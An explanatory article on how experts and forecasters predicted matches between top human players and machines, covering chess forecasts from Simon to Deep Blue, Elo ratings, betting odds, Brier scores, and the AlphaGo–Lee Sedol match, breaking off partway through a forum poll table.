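# Forecasting matches between human experts and machines, and why confident majorities get them wrong

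## What does it mean to forecast a match between a person and a machine?

For decades, developers have tested game-playing programs in public matches against leading human players, first at chess and later at Go, poker and video games. Before several of these matches, people who knew the game well confidently predicted that the human would win, and they were wrong. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* then reported that experts thought the world champion, Lee Sedol, might still beat it in March 2016, but he lost.

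How bad a prediction was depends on exactly what the person predicted, when, and how confidently. The forecasters are mostly specialists in the game, such as professional players, commentators and strong amateurs. Generalist forecasters, who forecast many kinds of events and have no special skill at the game, have also recorded predictions, mainly on forecasting websites.

### Matches, milestones and single games

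A match forecast is a probability, or a stated favourite, for one scheduled contest between named opponents. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a question on a public forecasting site, asked for a match forecast and drew 571 forecasters. A milestone forecast is a prediction of the year a machine will first reach a given level, such as beating the world champion. Forecasting sites tend to turn milestones into yes-or-no questions with a deadline. One example is *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on Metaculus, another public forecasting site. Users put the chance at 90%, and it happened.

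A person can be right about when machines will overtake human experts and wrong about who will win a particular match, or the reverse. Someone who once guessed that a program would beat the best Go player in about 2025 missed the milestone by nine years, but that guess does not show whom they would have backed in February 2016, when they could study the games against Fan Hui. A professional might have expected machines to take over within two years and still have backed Lee for March. A milestone forecast requires a view on years of research and funding. A confident error about a match is harder to excuse, because the forecaster only has to judge two opponents on a known date, usually with some earlier games to study.

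The date of a forecast matters as much as the probability, because only a forecast made before the first game tests whether anyone predicted the result. Good Judgment Open's crowd forecast, which combines the probabilities given by everyone who answered, ended at 98% for AlphaGo. But the question stayed open until 12 March, after play had begun, so people who had watched AlphaGo win could still update their forecasts.

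Forecasting a match also differs from forecasting a single game. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a running account of the five games, records that Lee lost the match by losing the first three games, then won the fourth. Anyone who had predicted that AlphaGo would win every game was therefore right about the match but overestimated the machine. Some forecasters leaned that way during the match, when 73 of them gave a combined answer of 25% to Metaculus' question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*

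Many specialists never stated a probability. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a poll thread on a forum for Go players, one contributor voted for Lee to win by four games to one, while granting that five more months of training might close the gap. The vote doesn't record that doubt, because a person who is 55% sure and a person who is 99% sure tick the same box. For the same reason, the share of voters who back a player is not the probability that the player wins.

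### Elo ratings and expected score

To judge what a reasonable forecast would have been, we need a measure of how strong the two sides were. Chess has had a good one since around 1960, when the physicist Arpad Elo reworked the United States federation's rating system. The world federation, FIDE, adopted his system in 1970. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and Elo (1978) explained in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that only the differences between ratings are meaningful. He kept 2,000 as the mark of a strong club player because players were used to it, but another number would have worked as well.

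The difference between two ratings gives the expected score, which is the average number of points per game that a player should make, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. The usual formula is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

where E is the player's expected score and the two R's are the ratings. It is easier to read as a ratio. Each 400 points of advantage multiplies by ten the ratio of the stronger side's expected points to the weaker side's. At 400 points the ratio is 10 to 1, so the stronger side takes 10 of every 11 points, or 91%. At 200 points the ratio is the square root of ten, about 3.16 to 1, and 3.16 divided by 4.16 is 76%.

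| Rating difference | Ratio of expected points | Expected score of the stronger side | Expected points in five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% | 3.8 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 4.5 |

(Elo himself used a slightly different curve, based on the normal distribution. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes how the American federation later switched to the formula above. The official table of FIDE (2023) still matches the older curve, with 92% in place of 91% at 400 points. For present purposes the gap is too small to matter.)

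The scale helps in interpreting other people's forecasts. The crowd gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one of three games. If the games were independent and his chance was the same in each, that is about 9% per game, the expected score of a player some 400 points weaker than the opponent. That is a very large gap to infer from two games.

In chess, a player's expected score is higher than their chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that between 35% and 55% of games between equally rated strong humans end in a draw, as do between 46% and 84% of games between equally rated top programs. The chance of a win is the expected score minus half the chance of a draw. Berg's fitted model puts the chance of a draw at about 34% when a player rated 2,700 has the white pieces against one rated 2,500. The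 stronger player, whose expected score is 76%, then has a 59% chance of winning, a 34% chance of drawing and a 7% chance of losing. Draws are very rare in Go, so the expected score and the chance of winning are nearly equal. The stronger side's chance of winning a whole match is usually higher than its chance of winning one game.

The formula broadly holds up, with small departures. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* compared Elo's curve with 1.54 million FIDE-rated games from 2007 to 2010, and the results followed the same overall shape. Regan notes that players with a 200-point advantage score a little under 75%. Berg likewise found that weaker humans do somewhat better against much stronger ones than the formula implies, but that weaker chess programs do somewhat worse. He studied games between humans and games between programs separately, so we can't tell from his data which pattern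 holds when a human plays a program. For a mixed match, the formula is a sensible first estimate that could easily be off by a few percentage points.

A bigger problem is getting a rating for the machine. After an event, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and expected scores, where K is a constant that sets how fast old results fade. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers and 10 for players who have reached 2,400, so a grandmaster who beats an equal gains 5 points. A rating therefore summarizes past games, and Berg points out that it lags behind real changes in strength if K is too low. The lag does little harm with a thirty-year-old champion, whose strength changes slowly, but a program whose developers improve it every month can be far stronger than it was when it last played in public.

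A new program often has no rating, and FIDE does not rate a match in which one of the players is unrated. One can still compute a performance rating, the rating at which the program's expected score would equal its actual score. Elo wanted at least thirty games for a reasonably confident figure. He also noted that the method does not work when a player wins every game, since no finite rating difference produces an expected score of 100%. Go has Elo-type ratings too, and AlphaGo's five straight wins over Fan Hui raised this problem. They were strong evidence that AlphaGo was the better player but very poor evidence of the size of its advantage, on which its chances against Lee depended.

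### What betting odds imply

Bookmakers offered odds on some matches, and odds can be read as a probability. At 4 to 1 against a player, a bettor who stakes £1 wins £4 if the player wins and loses the £1 otherwise. The bettor breaks even on average if the player wins one time in five, so the implied probability is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. At 5 to 1 against, it is 1/6, or 16.7%. Decimal odds give the total returned per £1 staked, including the stake, so 4 to 1 against becomes 5.0, and the implied probability is 1 divided by that number.

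These figures are slightly too high because bookmakers build in a profit. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) gives an example with decimal odds of 3 and 1.4 on two possible outcomes. The implied probabilities are 33% and 71%, which total nearly 105%, and the excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin. The usual correction is to divide each probability by the sum, which gives 32% and 68%.

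Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, object that this correction assumes bettors lose the same share of their stakes on every outcome. In practice they tend to lose more on outsiders than on favourites (the "favourite-longshot bias"), so an outsider's real chance is usually somewhat lower than even the corrected figure. The paper's evidence comes from 90,014 football matches, and the size of the bias may not carry over to a one-off contest between a champion and a computer, where bettors have far less history to go on. When a press report quotes only the outsider's odds, readers cannot calculate the margin and remove it, but because of both the margin and the bias, 5 to 1 against probably meant a chance somewhat below 16.7%.

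### Calibration and the Brier score

We can check a probability forecast against what happened, but we learn little from a single result. If a forecaster gives the machine a 20% chance and the machine wins, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the one-in-five outcome happened.

The ambiguity shrinks over many forecasts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dawid gives the standard definition in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30%, about 30% happen in the long run. The meteorologist Glenn Brier gave an early example of poor calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In the 85 rain forecasts he tabulated, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

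Calibration alone is a weak standard. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every single day is perfectly calibrated and of no use in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Brier's own score also rewards forecasts that separate the wet days from the dry ones. In the version used by Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the squared differences for both outcomes, so his scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. Published scores come in both forms.)

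Suppose one forecaster gives the machine a 20% chance of winning a match and another gives it 65%.

- If the machine wins, the first scores (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64 and the second (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12.
- If the machine loses, the first scores 0.20² = 0.04 and the second 0.65² = 0.42.

Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for having no opinion. Over many such matches, the first forecaster will have the better average if machines win fewer than 42.5% of them, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and the second will if machines win more. The Metaculus crowd's 25% for Lee to win one of the last three games scores 0.56, nearly as bad as the 20% forecast above, but the crowd underestimated the human rather than the machine.

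Squaring the error rewards honesty. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is due to chance, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is zero only when q equals p, so on average a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating confidence or hedging.

Chance plays a large part, though, and contests between champions and machines are few. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions and found that a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only about three times in four. A handful of matches is too few to rank forecasters precisely, but it can still reveal a strong bias in one direction. If specialists gave the machine a 20% chance in each of five matches, and that figure was right, the machine would win all five about once in 3,000 tries, assuming independent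 results.

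## How well did experts foresee the computer's victory at chess?

Chess has the longest record of forecasts about people and machines. In 1957 a researcher predicted a date by which a computer would be world champion, and in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Most forecasts from those forty years were about when computers would reach a milestone, so it is natural to measure their error in years. Forecasts of match results came mostly at the end of the period, around Kasparov's matches in 1996 and 1997.

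### Early forecasts in the machine's favour

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the passage. Simon based his prediction on the speed of research and a few early programs, including one that played a fair game of checkers and several that could handle the rudiments of chess.

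That was weak support. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), written by the builders of a later chess machine, says that programmers could not even get a computer to follow the rules of chess until 1958, and that it took another eight years for a program to play like an average tournament player. The best program was still at about that level when Simon's ten years ran out, thirty years before the champion's defeat.

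Simon never withdrew the forecast. When a colleague asked him for the reference, he replied that he considered his four predictions, only one of which was about chess, "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He expected the computer's victory at chess to take ten years, and it took forty. He does deserve some credit for saying that it would happen at all, which several specialists later denied.

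In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leading figure in artificial intelligence, in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy responded with a forecast, eleven years after Simon's, that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side.

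Levy was earning £895 a year at the time. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he remembered being "absolutely certain" of winning, partly because he had easily beaten a program a few weeks before. Other researchers soon joined the bet. Seymour Papert said he would bet on five years rather than ten. Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert, and let him bet £250 on the original ten-year terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had worked on a chess program himself, bet another £250. In about 1974 Michie doubled his share, with a side bet that a program he had helped to develop would be the one to win. That brought the total to £1,250.

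An even-money bet shows only that each side thinks its chance of winning is above 50%. Michie's decision to increase his bet is more informative, because it shows that he had become more confident even though more than half the time had passed and no program had come close to beating Levy. Michie was planning to work on chess programs himself and apparently trusted his own ideas.

Levy won the deciding match, in August and September 1978, beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, by 4½ to 1½. He escaped with a draw from a losing position in the second game and lost the fourth. His 75% score is what the Elo formula predicts for a player rated about 190 points above the opponent. He then helped fund a prize for the first program to beat him, which nobody collected until December 1989, eleven years later than McCarthy had predicted. Chess for All Ages (2015) reproduces a newsgroup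 report from that month of Levy's 4–0 defeat by Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University.

### From "science fiction" to a date

Levy, by contrast, underestimated computers. In 1973, halfway through the bet, he wrote that a computer champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints the remark. He added that he would still win the bet if it ran for another ten years, and that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the end of the century. He saw no conceptual progress in more than two decades of work.

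Levy was right about the ten-year extension, which would have ended in August 1988, more than a year before Deep Thought beat him. He was right about the International Master title only on a technicality, because programs could not hold one. Deep Thought was playing above that level by the summer of 1990, when, according to Hsu and colleagues, it had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters and had a US rating of 2552. The world champion lost to a computer 24 years after Levy had said the idea belonged in fiction. Levy judged the first fifteen years well but was badly wrong about the period after that. His reasoning was also flawed, because programs turned out not to need the conceptual progress he was waiting for. Much of their improvement came from faster hardware, which let them look further ahead.

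The 1978 match changed his mind, even though he won it by three points. He wrote afterwards that the program was much stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. In a 1979 interview with *Omni* magazine, he said he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would eventually be a terrifyingly good world champion.

Many experts were slow to foresee the computer's victory at chess. In 1984 a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way." Ten months later the computer Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former world title contender, in a tournament in California.

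Kasparov then told Deep Thought's builders that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" (Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion.) The machine that beat him in 1997 searched about 200 million. He judged the machines of the time more accurately. In October 1989 he easily won two games against Deep Thought, and shortly afterwards he said that computers were no threat to the champion for now, which remained true for several years.

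Larsen's defeat made some people overconfident in the machine. Hans Berliner, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former world correspondence champion, predicted that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. Rocks reported the prediction in a February 1989 newspaper column, *'Deep Thought' in chess*, and wrote that programmers had always been "wildly optimistic". He added that every chess writer who had said "never" had also been wrong. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be champion within four years.

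Hsu and his colleagues made the most detailed argument. They planned a machine a thousand times faster than Deep Thought, and from the observed relation between speed and strength they expected it to play at a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. With other improvements, they thought it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992". That date was too early, though it was the earliest they thought possible and not their best guess. Their strength estimate was also too high. A 500-point advantage implies an expected score of 95%, and the 1997 machine scored 58% against Kasparov, though it was only about a fifth as fast as they had planned.

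McCarthy did better the second time. In a June 1989 draft of *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) thought it plausible that within ten years known techniques and better hardware would produce programs able to beat the world champion under normal match conditions. He expected them to use special chess hardware. Deep Blue, which did use special chips, beat the world champion eight years later.

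### The survey of 1989

The best evidence of what informed people expected as a group comes from *How Computers Play Chess* (1991), by Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn. The details here are second-hand, from Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), a newsgroup discussion in which Jay Whitley summarized the book's first chapter.

According to Whitley, Levy plotted the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and, in 1986, extrapolated that programs would reach the world champion's level in 1994. The book also listed answers from 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, who were asked when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. The mean of the answers that gave a year was 2005. Whitley put the median at about 2000, apparently by reading down the list.

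The median forecast, made eight years ahead, missed by only about three years. That is a good forecast, so it would be wrong to say simply that experts never saw the result coming. The mean is later than the median because a few very late dates pulled it up, even though it leaves out David Cahlander, who answered "never", which can't be averaged with a year. The median can include his answer as the latest on the list.

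The individual answers ranged widely. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chip, said 1994, Larry Kaufman said 1995, and Levy said 2014. Hsu was partly forecasting his own work schedule, which gave him information that others lacked but a reason for optimism too.

Levy's answer is odd because it departs from his own graph, which three years earlier had pointed to 1994. The graph was off by three years and his personal estimate by seventeen, so setting the trend aside made his forecast much worse. He must have expected the trend to slow sharply or had some other reason to distrust it, but Whitley's summary does not include his explanation.

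The wording of the question also mattered, because "defeat" could mean winning one game or winning a match. When Whitley put the question to the newsgroup in 1993, several readers gave a separate answer for each. One guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Another said 1993 and 2003. A third chose 1996 for a game but said a match would never happen, because no champion would agree to one after losing a game to a machine that kept getting stronger.

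Two of the three readers correctly predicted the year of the computer's first win, a game against Kasparov in February 1996. All three expected ten years or more to pass between that win and a match victory, but it took fifteen months. The third reader argued reasonably about incentives but overlooked money. IBM put up $1.1 million for the rematch, with $700,000 for the winner.

### How a known weakness misled an expert

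Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist whose program Cray Blitz had won the 1986 world computer championship, gave the year 2000 as his answer in the survey. When Whitley asked him in the newsgroup whether he had changed his mind, Hyatt said he now suspected that the computer's victory would come between 2010 and 2020.

Hyatt's reason was a specific defect in his program that had puzzled him for a couple of years. A passed pawn has no enemy pawns ahead of it on its own file or the neighbouring ones, so it can threaten to reach the far end of the board and become a queen. An isolated pawn has no friendly pawns beside it to protect it. A pawn that is both can win the game or be lost, depending on how quickly each side can bring up its pieces. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program couldn't because the outcome lay too many moves ahead for it to calculate. In a tournament two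 weeks earlier, it had created such a pawn in a solid position, tied up its pieces defending it, and was lucky to draw.

He inferred from this that programs needed much better chess knowledge before they could beat a player like Kasparov. He thought general rules might help them surpass masters, but that the very best humans would survive the programs' tactics and exploit their errors of judgment.

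The problems Hyatt described were all real, and he knew them in more detail than almost anyone. But the fact that programs misjudged these positions didn't mean they couldn't win until they stopped. A machine that is poor at one part of the game can still score more points overall if it is good enough at the rest. Hyatt had seen this himself, and wrote in the same message that computers were already beating humans tactically from positions full of weaknesses.

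Hyatt's own ratings should also have made him doubt his revised dates of 2010 or 2020. In a later message he put Kasparov 200 to 300 points above the best programs. Closing that gap by those dates would have taken a gain of only 7 to 18 points a year. The best programs had gained about 50 points a year between 1979, when one first passed 2000, and 1990. Progress might well have become harder near the top, but his dates required it to slow to about a third of that pace or less.

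This table compares the dated forecasts with Kasparov's defeat in May 1997.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years too early |
| Levy's extrapolation | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Berliner | about 1989 | by about 1992 | 5 years too early |
| McCarthy | 1989 | by 1999 | correct |
| Hsu, in the survey | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
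| Kaufman, in the survey | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years too early |
| Survey median | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years too late |
| Survey mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years too late |
| Levy, in the survey | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| Adams | 1990 | by 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

### The 1996 match

Kasparov first played a full match against Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. Levy told *Popular Science* beforehand that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to, and said he would stake his life on it. Others also favoured Kasparov but expected the machine to score some points. The English grandmaster Raymond Keene forecast 4–2. The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017) reports that Kasparov, according to his later memoir, forecast the same score.

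Kasparov also showed his confidence when negotiating the purse. Time's *Kasparov deep blue funk* reports that he rejected a 60–40 split of the $500,000 between winner and loser and asked for winner-take-all. The sides settled on 80–20. Anyone who thinks their chance of winning is above 50% expects to earn more from a more unequal split, so we can't tell from his demand how far above 50% he put his chances. But a player with serious doubts would probably have preferred the larger guaranteed share.

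Deep Blue won the first game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov won the last two and took the match 4–2. Keene and Kasparov had predicted the score exactly. Levy had picked the right winner, but by predicting 6–0 he gave the machine almost no chance in any game, and it took a third of the points. According to Maclean's (1996), Levy was already comparing Deep Blue's style to that of the former world champion Bobby Fischer during the match.

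The specialists who backed Kasparov in 1996 were right, and that success made them more confident the next time. He had found weaknesses in the program and grown stronger as the match went on. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, recall a consensus that his dominance would only have increased if the two had kept playing.

### The 1997 rematch

Schaeffer and Plaat report that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch in New York in May 1997. In *Kasparov* (1997), the United States Chess Federation told visitors that the computer would be even better this time but that experts still favoured the champion. Keene repeated his forecast of 4–2 in his column *Mind-bending* (1997). Rob Lake (1997) of the University of Alberta says he did the same. In a book extract on the website Chess Tigers, an unnamed grandmaster remembers being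 sure that Kasparov would win both matches.

The experts who expected Kasparov to win had reasonable grounds. He had won the previous match convincingly. He had just scored 8½ out of 11 against elite opponents at a tournament in Linares, and his rating had risen to a record 2820. Keene argued that although the machine had been upgraded, Kasparov had learned how computers "think", and that computers were still poor at long-range planning.

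The forecasters knew far less about the machine. Outsiders knew that IBM had redesigned its chess chip and that a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had been working on the program full-time since August 1996. IBM said the machine was twice as fast as before. Any other improvement since the last public games was private progress, known only to the developers. A smaller version of the machine had played exhibition games, but the full one had stayed in the laboratory. In January, *Deeper Blue?* (Saunders, 1997) reported that IBM's team thought its chances had improved.

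A score of 4–2 corresponds to an advantage of about 120 Elo points, and it was also the score of the previous match. So Keene and Lake were in effect predicting that fifteen months of work on the machine would do no more than offset Kasparov's own improvement. They knew about that work. Lake wrote that everybody knew the program was stronger, and Keene credited it with examining a billion positions a second, about five times the true figure.

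Kasparov won the first game with patient positional chess, and confidence in him rose again. Schaeffer and Plaat recall that everyone seemed to be predicting a rout, and Lake heard the same from spectators and experts. Benjamin was disappointed, because his tests had convinced him that the program could play much better. Later analysis partly supported him by showing that Deep Blue could have drawn the game even after the exchange of queens.

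Deep Blue won the second game with the kind of slow, positional play that people thought computers could not manage. Kasparov was shaken and suggested that humans might have chosen some of the moves, which IBM denied. The next day he learned that he had resigned a position he could have drawn. The next three games were drawn. Strong players watching the fourth and fifth expected him to win, and analysts later found that he had missed a win in at least the fourth. In the sixth he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned on the nineteenth. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

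Kasparov's defeat is evidence against the experts' estimate, but it doesn't refute it. If his true expected score was 67%, and about a third of games ended in draws, he would lose a six-game match roughly one time in eleven. The match was also close. With draws in the second and sixth games, Kasparov would have won 3½–2½, still short of the four points that most experts expected. If Deep Blue had also found a draw in the first game, the match would have been tied.

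Kasparov's preparation is stronger evidence that people had misjudged the machine. He admitted that he had relied on the conventional wisdom about playing computers, which was to avoid early confrontations, play slowly and wait for positional mistakes. This worked only in the first game. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs. They also thought that IBM's team had made its largest gains in how the program evaluated positions, especially the kinds that computers had a reputation for playing badly. Keene's forecast, like Hyatt's before it, had depended on those weaknesses.

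### Was the machine already stronger?

Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, so they did not think the result proved Deep Blue the better player. They also pointed out that the machine had not earned its place by beating other leading grandmasters, and that an opponent with a different style, such as Karpov, might have given it trouble. Chabris (1997), a former chess editor, concluded from the same six games that Deep Blue was one of the greatest players of all time.

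Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of six implies an advantage of about 60 rating points over Kasparov, but six games are far too few to distinguish that from equality. Deep Blue could well have been among the best players in history without being better than Kasparov.

Levy (1997) reached much the same position in *Crystal Balls*, a paper that reviewed two decades of predictions to see who had been nearly right and by how much. He compared the predictions with two extrapolations, one based on how many positions programs examined per second and the other on their gain in strength per year. Little more than a year after staking his life on a 6–0 win for Kasparov, he concluded that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. He did not place it above Kasparov.

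If Deep Blue was only about equal to Kasparov, the errors in the table depend on what the forecasters were predicting. Whitley took the survey question to mean when a computer would be demonstrably better than the champion, which one narrow win did not establish. IBM never played a rematch. Three matches between leading players and commercially available programs were tied in 2002 and 2003. Such programs won decisively in 2005 and again in 2006, when one beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik. By Whitley's stricter standard, the survey's mean of 2005 was almost exactly right, and its median of 2000 was a few years too early.

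## Who was wrong about AlphaGo and Lee Sedol?

Go programs lagged far behind chess programs for decades. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory, and there are about 10^170 legal positions. Just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud wrote in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* that Zen, until recently considered the best Go program, was far below the best professionals. Most people who followed the game expected computers to need many more years to catch up. After learning that AlphaGo had beaten a professional, they had six weeks to change their minds before it played Lee.

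### A decade to go

Amateur Go players hold grades called dan. One grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player puts on the board before play starts. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year, and that if this continued they might beat the world champion in about a decade, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later.

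Bostrom's extrapolation was cautious, and it matched what Go players thought. In a *Nature* interview reprinted by Scientific American, Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the match against Fan Hui, said players had expected to wait another ten years or so. Some expected far longer. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016) reports that the Go community had thought it would take a few generations.

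Either AlphaGo broke the trend or Bostrom overestimated how far the programs still had to go. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that the distance had been shorter than it looked. He estimated that the best programs had reached 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012, that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 grades stronger than those programs, and that the best humans were only one or two grades above that version. The best humans would then have been 5 to 7 grades above the programs of 2012, which, improving by one grade a year, would have caught up between 2017 and 2019. On these figures, AlphaGo was only one to three years early.

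Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who was debating Christiano at the time, doubted that the 2012 programs had been so strong. He thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo's successors were far ahead of the trend, by about ten years at his best guess.

### The news of January 2016

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result to itself until *Nature* published its paper on 27 January 2016. Metaculus opened its question about whether a program would beat any ranked professional in 2016 on 22 December, about two months after a program had shown that it could. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), forecasters put the chance at 30% before the news and 90% after it. The 30% was a reasonable answer on public information, but private progress had made it obsolete before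 anyone entered a forecast. (The figure stopped at 90% because people disagreed about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count.)

At the same time, DeepMind announced a five-game match between AlphaGo and Lee in Seoul between 9 and 15 March, for a $1 million prize. Lee had been the dominant player of the past decade, although Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia put him fourth in the world by the time of the match.

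Fan was a much weaker player than Lee. He held the second of nine professional grades, and Cauwet and Teytaud placed him between 600th and 700th in the world. Anders Kierulf, a 3-dan amateur who writes Go software, says in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* that Fan had also won two unofficial games against AlphaGo.

The public also had some information about how fast AlphaGo was improving. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, the thread on a forum for Go players, one member estimated that AlphaGo had risen from about 3 dan in February 2015 to about 9 dan in October, a gain of six grades in eight months. The starting figure was hearsay from a man who had taught Go to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and the member called it weak evidence. But even if the gain was only three grades, AlphaGo had improved several times faster than the programs Bostrom had described.

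### How the professionals judged AlphaGo

Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. According to Youkyung Lee, he said at a press conference on 22 February that AlphaGo had played slightly below his level in October and hadn't had enough time to improve since, but that in a year or two the result would be hard to guess. American Go E-Journal's *Man vs. Machine* (2016) quotes a statement in which he was confident of winning "at least this time". He was right that machines would soon catch up with him, but his forecast for the match was wrong because they did so sooner than he expected.

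Other leading professionals agreed with him. *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a blog post written a month after the match, collects their predictions. Lee Changho, one of the great players of the previous generation, thought Lee Sedol would win this time. So did Ke Jie, who had believed until then that a computer could not beat a human for at least ten years. Kang Dongyoon had gone through the Fan Hui games and found AlphaGo played very well but made huge mistakes in standard positions. He expected it to win some games and lose the match, but said he would have been afraid of the result himself.

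The experts who expected Lee to win had specific reasons. Myungwan Kim, another top-grade professional, reviewed AlphaGo's earlier games and thought it made mistakes typical of a 5-dan amateur because it didn't properly account for how distant parts of the board affect each other. Rémi Coulom, who had written a leading Go program, suspected that a fight on one side of the board would not properly influence AlphaGo's evaluation of the other side, because of how its neural network was built. The network had twelve layers, each of which combined information from a small neighbourhood. The first layer reached two points in each direction and the other eleven reached one more point each, so information could travel at most 13 points across a board 19 points wide.

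Researchers also backed Lee. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had analysed Kasparov's defeat in 1997 and written a program that solved draughts, told *Nature* that he would put his money on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and recalled that chess machines had started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but needed another eight years to beat the champion. But he thought AlphaGo could reach champion level within a year or two.

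The specialists were probably right about the games they had studied. Cauwet and Teytaud reported that DeepMind's engineers accepted that the October version would not have beaten Lee. But the engineers said the current version was much more powerful. So the forecast depended on how much AlphaGo had improved in five months, and professional skill at reading the October games was little help in judging that.

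Some specialists recognized that AlphaGo could have improved since October. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean national team, said that Lee would win easily if AlphaGo was still at its October level, but that nobody knew how much progress it had made. Kierulf listed ways DeepMind could improve it before the match, such as training the network that evaluates the board on 100 million positions instead of 30 million. He expected AlphaGo to be significantly stronger in March, but still predicted that Lee would win the match and lose only a game or two.

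Cauwet and Teytaud were more careful. They pointed out that only DeepMind could test the new version, and concluded that the company's optimistic prediction might prove reliable. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. She had been shocked that anyone would challenge Lee Sedol with a computer, but changed her mind after hearing more about AlphaGo. This is only one case, but it suggests that the professionals might have made quite different forecasts if they had known more about the machine.

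### How Go players voted

The forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* included a poll in which members chose a winner and a score. The poll now shows 113 votes.

| Predicted result | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lee wins 5–0 | 29 | 26% |
| Lee wins 4–1 | 35 | 31% |
| Lee wins 3–2 | 16 | 14% |
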